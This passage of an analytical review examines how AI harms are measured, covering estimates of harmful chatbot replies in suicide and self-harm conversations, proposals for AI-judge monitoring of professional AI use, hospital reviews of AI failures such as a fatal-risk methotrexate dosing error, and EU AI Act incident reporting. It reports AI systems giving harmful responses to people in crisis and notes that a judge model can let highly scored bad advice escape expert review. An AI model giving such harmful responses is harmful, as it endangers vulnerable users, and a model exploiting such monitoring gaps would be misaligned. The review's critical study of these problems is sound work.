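| Matching entries in the OECD's monitor | 8 | 77 | 9.6 |
| Individual cases in the OECD's monitor, without duplicates and general stories | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Estimated conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million | 3 |
| Estimated conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 |
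| Harmful responses per conversation | 60% | 33% | 0.56 |

On these estimates, the number of harmful responses grew by two thirds while the risk per conversation fell by almost half. Mengesha and colleagues call this trend "mitigating", but after allowing for uncertainty they give that classification a probability of only 58.6%. They give a 9.8% probability that both use and risk were rising, and otherwise the trend is too unclear to classify. Someone who saw only the database entries would conclude that the danger had grown six- to tenfold.

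The apparent fall in risk depends on one company's tests. The harm estimate is the number of conversations multiplied by an assumed share of harmful responses, so dividing harm by conversations gives back that share. Mengesha and colleagues infer the share from OpenAI's tests of its own models on difficult conversations, putting it at 60% until July 2025, then 20%, and 8% from October. They apply these figures to every company's chatbots. If real conversations improved less than the tests, or other chatbots improved less than ChatGPT, the risk may hardly have fallen. The calculation also treats the harm and exposure estimates as independent, although the harm estimate is calculated from the exposure estimate.

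The companies' usage data would improve the estimates, but they cover only users. Parikh and colleagues compare relying on such data to studying the effects of smoking only in people who buy cigarettes.

### Proposals for an "AI epidemiology"

*Toward AI epidemiology* (Tempest-Walters, 2026) proposes measuring routine use instead of waiting for incidents. Whenever a professional such as a doctor or a loan officer consults an AI system, a second AI model would summarize the exchange in a few standard fields, including what the professional asked, what the system recommended and why, and how serious a mistake would be. It would also score how well the advice fits the institution's policies and the available evidence. The institution could then find, for example, that one type of cancer recommendation often conflicts with policy, without knowing what happens inside the system that gave the advice.

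Tempest-Walters takes Hill and Doll's work on smoking as the precedent, but they counted deaths, which can be recorded without relying on the thing being studied. Here one opaque model judges another, and Tempest-Walters acknowledges the circularity. The proposed safeguards include written scoring rules, reference documents, a judge from a different model family and a check that its scores agree with those of human experts (kappa of at least 0.61). So far, a small demonstration has shown that the judge gives the same scores twice, though those scores could be wrong both times.

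The design could hide such mistakes because the expert's screen flags an answer for review only if the judge gives it a medium or low score. Experts can still contest other answers, but they are less likely to examine bad advice that the judge scored highly, so their corrections will mostly concern answers that the judge had already marked down. Having experts review a random sample of the high-scoring answers would help. The proposal also leaves it to later work to test whether low scores predict actual harm. Until that is done, it can standardise measurements but does not amount to an epidemiology.

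*AI Morbidity and Mortality* (Mui, Sittig and colleagues, 2026) proposes that hospitals review single AI failures by adapting the meetings in which surgeons review deaths and complications without assigning blame. The reviewers record what the AI system received and produced, what a safe answer would have been and what the staff did. They then classify the trigger, the mechanism, the effect on care and the remedy. If they can't reproduce an answer or the logs are missing, they record that as a limitation, and sometimes as a problem to correct.

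In one of five illustrative cases, an AI system accepts a pill bottle's wrong instruction to take methotrexate daily instead of weekly, a mistake that can be fatal. The suggested remedy, an automatic check of the dosing schedule, should help whatever happened inside the model. But the "mechanism" given is that the system deferred to a wrong source and failed to recognise the danger, which does little more than describe the error. Dekker's objection to "lost situation awareness" could be made here too.

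Two reviewers agreed on all 20 classifications in these cases. Their initials match two of the paper's four authors, and the cases were vignettes with clear errors, so outsiders will probably agree less often on messy real incidents. The Liverpool tool for drug reactions did much worse when people other than its designers tried it.

### What European rules ask about causes

The EU's AI Act requires a provider of a high-risk system to report a serious incident once it has established a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, even if the mechanism is unproven. Sidhu and colleagues give the deadlines as two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death and fifteen days for other serious incidents. The EU has postponed these duties, among others. According to Mengesha and colleagues, the Act separately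 requires providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office.

The reporting deadlines leave little time to find a cause. The first fault in Anthropic's incident began on 5 August 2025, and the company's public log, *Model output quality* (2025), shows that it was still adding Opus 3 to the list of affected models on 12 September, 38 days later. A provider that has to report within fifteen days will often be able to name only a suspected cause, so the authorities will need to ask for an update after the provider has tested it.

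Most failures will never reach the authorities. A serious incident involves death or serious harm to health, major disruption of infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment, and near misses don't count. Anthropic's weeks of degraded answers would probably not have qualified. Mengesha and colleagues note that the Act prescribes no method for analysing the data that providers must collect after release, and that nobody has to combine or publish the incident reports. An outside researcher who wants to know whether two companies' agents fail for the same reason will therefore still depend on what the companies choose to disclose.
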